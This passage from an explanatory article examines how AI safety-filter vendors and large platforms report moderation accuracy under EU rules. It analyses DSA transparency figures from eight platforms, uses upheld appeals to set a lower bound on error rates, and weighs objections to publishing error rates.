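A separate rule in the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this and other high-risk rules, according to the law firm Cooley. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

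A filter on a recipe app isn't high-risk under these rules. A company selling an AI hiring tool would have to state the tool's accuracy, but it's less clear that the company would have to give separate error rates for the tool's safety filter.

### What platforms have reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms, covering July to December 2025. The table below gives the platforms' overall figures for automated moderation. The last column, which isn't from the paper, shows what share of the tested content would have to be harmful for a platform's three figures to be consistent.

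| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No share fits |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
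| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

To get the last column, write *a* for accuracy, *q* for precision and *c* for recall. For every harmful item in the test, the system makes on average 1 − *c* misses and *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* wrongful removals. All the errors together make up 1 − *a* of the items, so

share of harmful content = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *c* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*).

YouTube reported a recall of 0.15%, which would mean that its system caught 15 of every 10,000 harmful items. A system that removed nothing would have matched its 98.9% accuracy, because only about 1% of the content was harmful. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. Trujillo and colleagues say that this gap in recall raises questions about how to interpret the figures. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated recall in an unusual way than that its filter missed almost everything.

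TikTok's figures suggest that nearly everything in its test was harmful, perhaps because it tested posts its system had already picked out. If so, the figures also imply that the system wrongly removed around 60% of the few harmless posts, though rounding makes that estimate very rough. Readers could then infer almost nothing from the 97.6% precision about how the system treats ordinary posts.

The precision, recall and accuracy that Snapchat reported can't all describe the same test. The first two imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged the results of several classifiers or used a different sample for each figure.

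The breakdown by language was incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content. An operator that doesn't track language would have trouble using a table of error rates by language.

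The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says people can now easily compare how many moderation decisions platforms make. Comparing how often those decisions are right would require shared definitions and similar test data, as well as a shared reporting form. The Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists newer reports that several of the eight platforms published in August 2026, so some of these problems may have been fixed.

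### Checking a promise against complaints

Outsiders can't repeat a vendor's or platform's tests without its data, but appeals provide a partial check. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level but more than twice as many succeeded, so at least some of the additional actions were probably mistakes. Davy points out that appeals can't show what share of Meta's actions were right, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

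Complaints can still show the minimum number of mistakes a platform made. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 removals after appeals. At least 4.7% of its removals were therefore wrong. If the platform had promised to keep this below 3%, it broke its promise, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. The conclusion would fail only if more than about 36% of the reversals weren't genuine corrections, for example because the platform restored posts as a goodwill gesture. The argument relies only on counting, though the paper is purely theoretical and all three authors work at Meta.

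An operator could use the same method on its filter. Suppose it expects a false positive rate of no more than 1%, and it upholds 1,200 complaints about blocks among 100,000 messages. The false positive rate on its traffic must then be at least 1.2%. If it upholds only 50 complaints, it learns very little, because most people whose harmless question is blocked will rephrase it or leave without complaining.

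Agarwal and colleagues note that this check can't enforce anything under the DSA, because the law doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance. The law also doesn't define "accuracy". A platform could define it as the share of decisions that it didn't reverse after a complaint, and then improve its score by rejecting more complaints. A vendor that attaches a range to "medium" should therefore publish the range, with a date, before testing, and measure the results on labelled messages rather than from complaints.

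### Objections to publishing error rates

Detailed error rates could help people evade a filter. If a vendor revealed that its filter missed far more hate speech in Arabic than in English, abusers would know which language to use. But they can already find this out by sending messages and seeing which get through. Without the published rates, an operator with Arabic-speaking users may not know that it needs extra reviewers. The vendor can also withhold the test messages and the exact thresholds, which would help an attacker more than the rates would.

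Publishing a weakness is still risky when it is new or unusually bad. EU rules for very large platforms suggest a way to handle this. These platforms must publish assessments of the risks their services create, and the European Commission says they may remove information from the public version only exceptionally and must justify each removal. One accepted reason is that publication would "cause significant vulnerabilities for the security of the service", according to the text reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2025). A filter vendor could similarly tell affected customers privately and withhold one figure from the public while it fixes the problem.

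Vendors might also tune their filters to the test. A vendor that trained on its own reference set could report a miss rate near zero without catching any more harm in real use. Outside testers could use messages the vendor hasn't seen, as FIDO's laboratories do for face recognition. But the testers have to send those messages to the vendor's service to get a result, so the messages won't stay secret unless the vendor agrees not to keep them. Regularly replacing some of the messages would help more. Replacing a quarter of the harmful ones each year would require 4,800 new examples for the eight languages.

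A vendor could also make its results look better by changing what it measures. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company with a fixed target may redefine which decisions the target covers, or choose a target too loose to miss. They suggest publishing the definition with the target and requiring the company to use the same target internally. For a filter, the vendor should also run each new version on the previous reference set, so that gains from an easier test aren't mistaken for improvements in the classifier.

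Microsoft's argument that no accuracy figure applies to every customer is harder to answer. A false positive rate measured on one set of chatbot conversations can double or triple on another, so an operator that planned its support staff around the 1% rate in a vendor's table could badly underestimate how many people it needs.

A vendor can reduce this problem by testing several kinds of traffic and reporting a figure for each. If it reported that the medium setting blocks 0.4% of harmless customer-service questions, 1% of homework questions and 6% of crime fiction, a publisher of thrillers would expect a rate closer to 6% than 1%. Without published figures, operators have to guess what "medium" will do. An operator that has a figure can at least read 400 of its own blocked messages to check whether the figure holds for its users.
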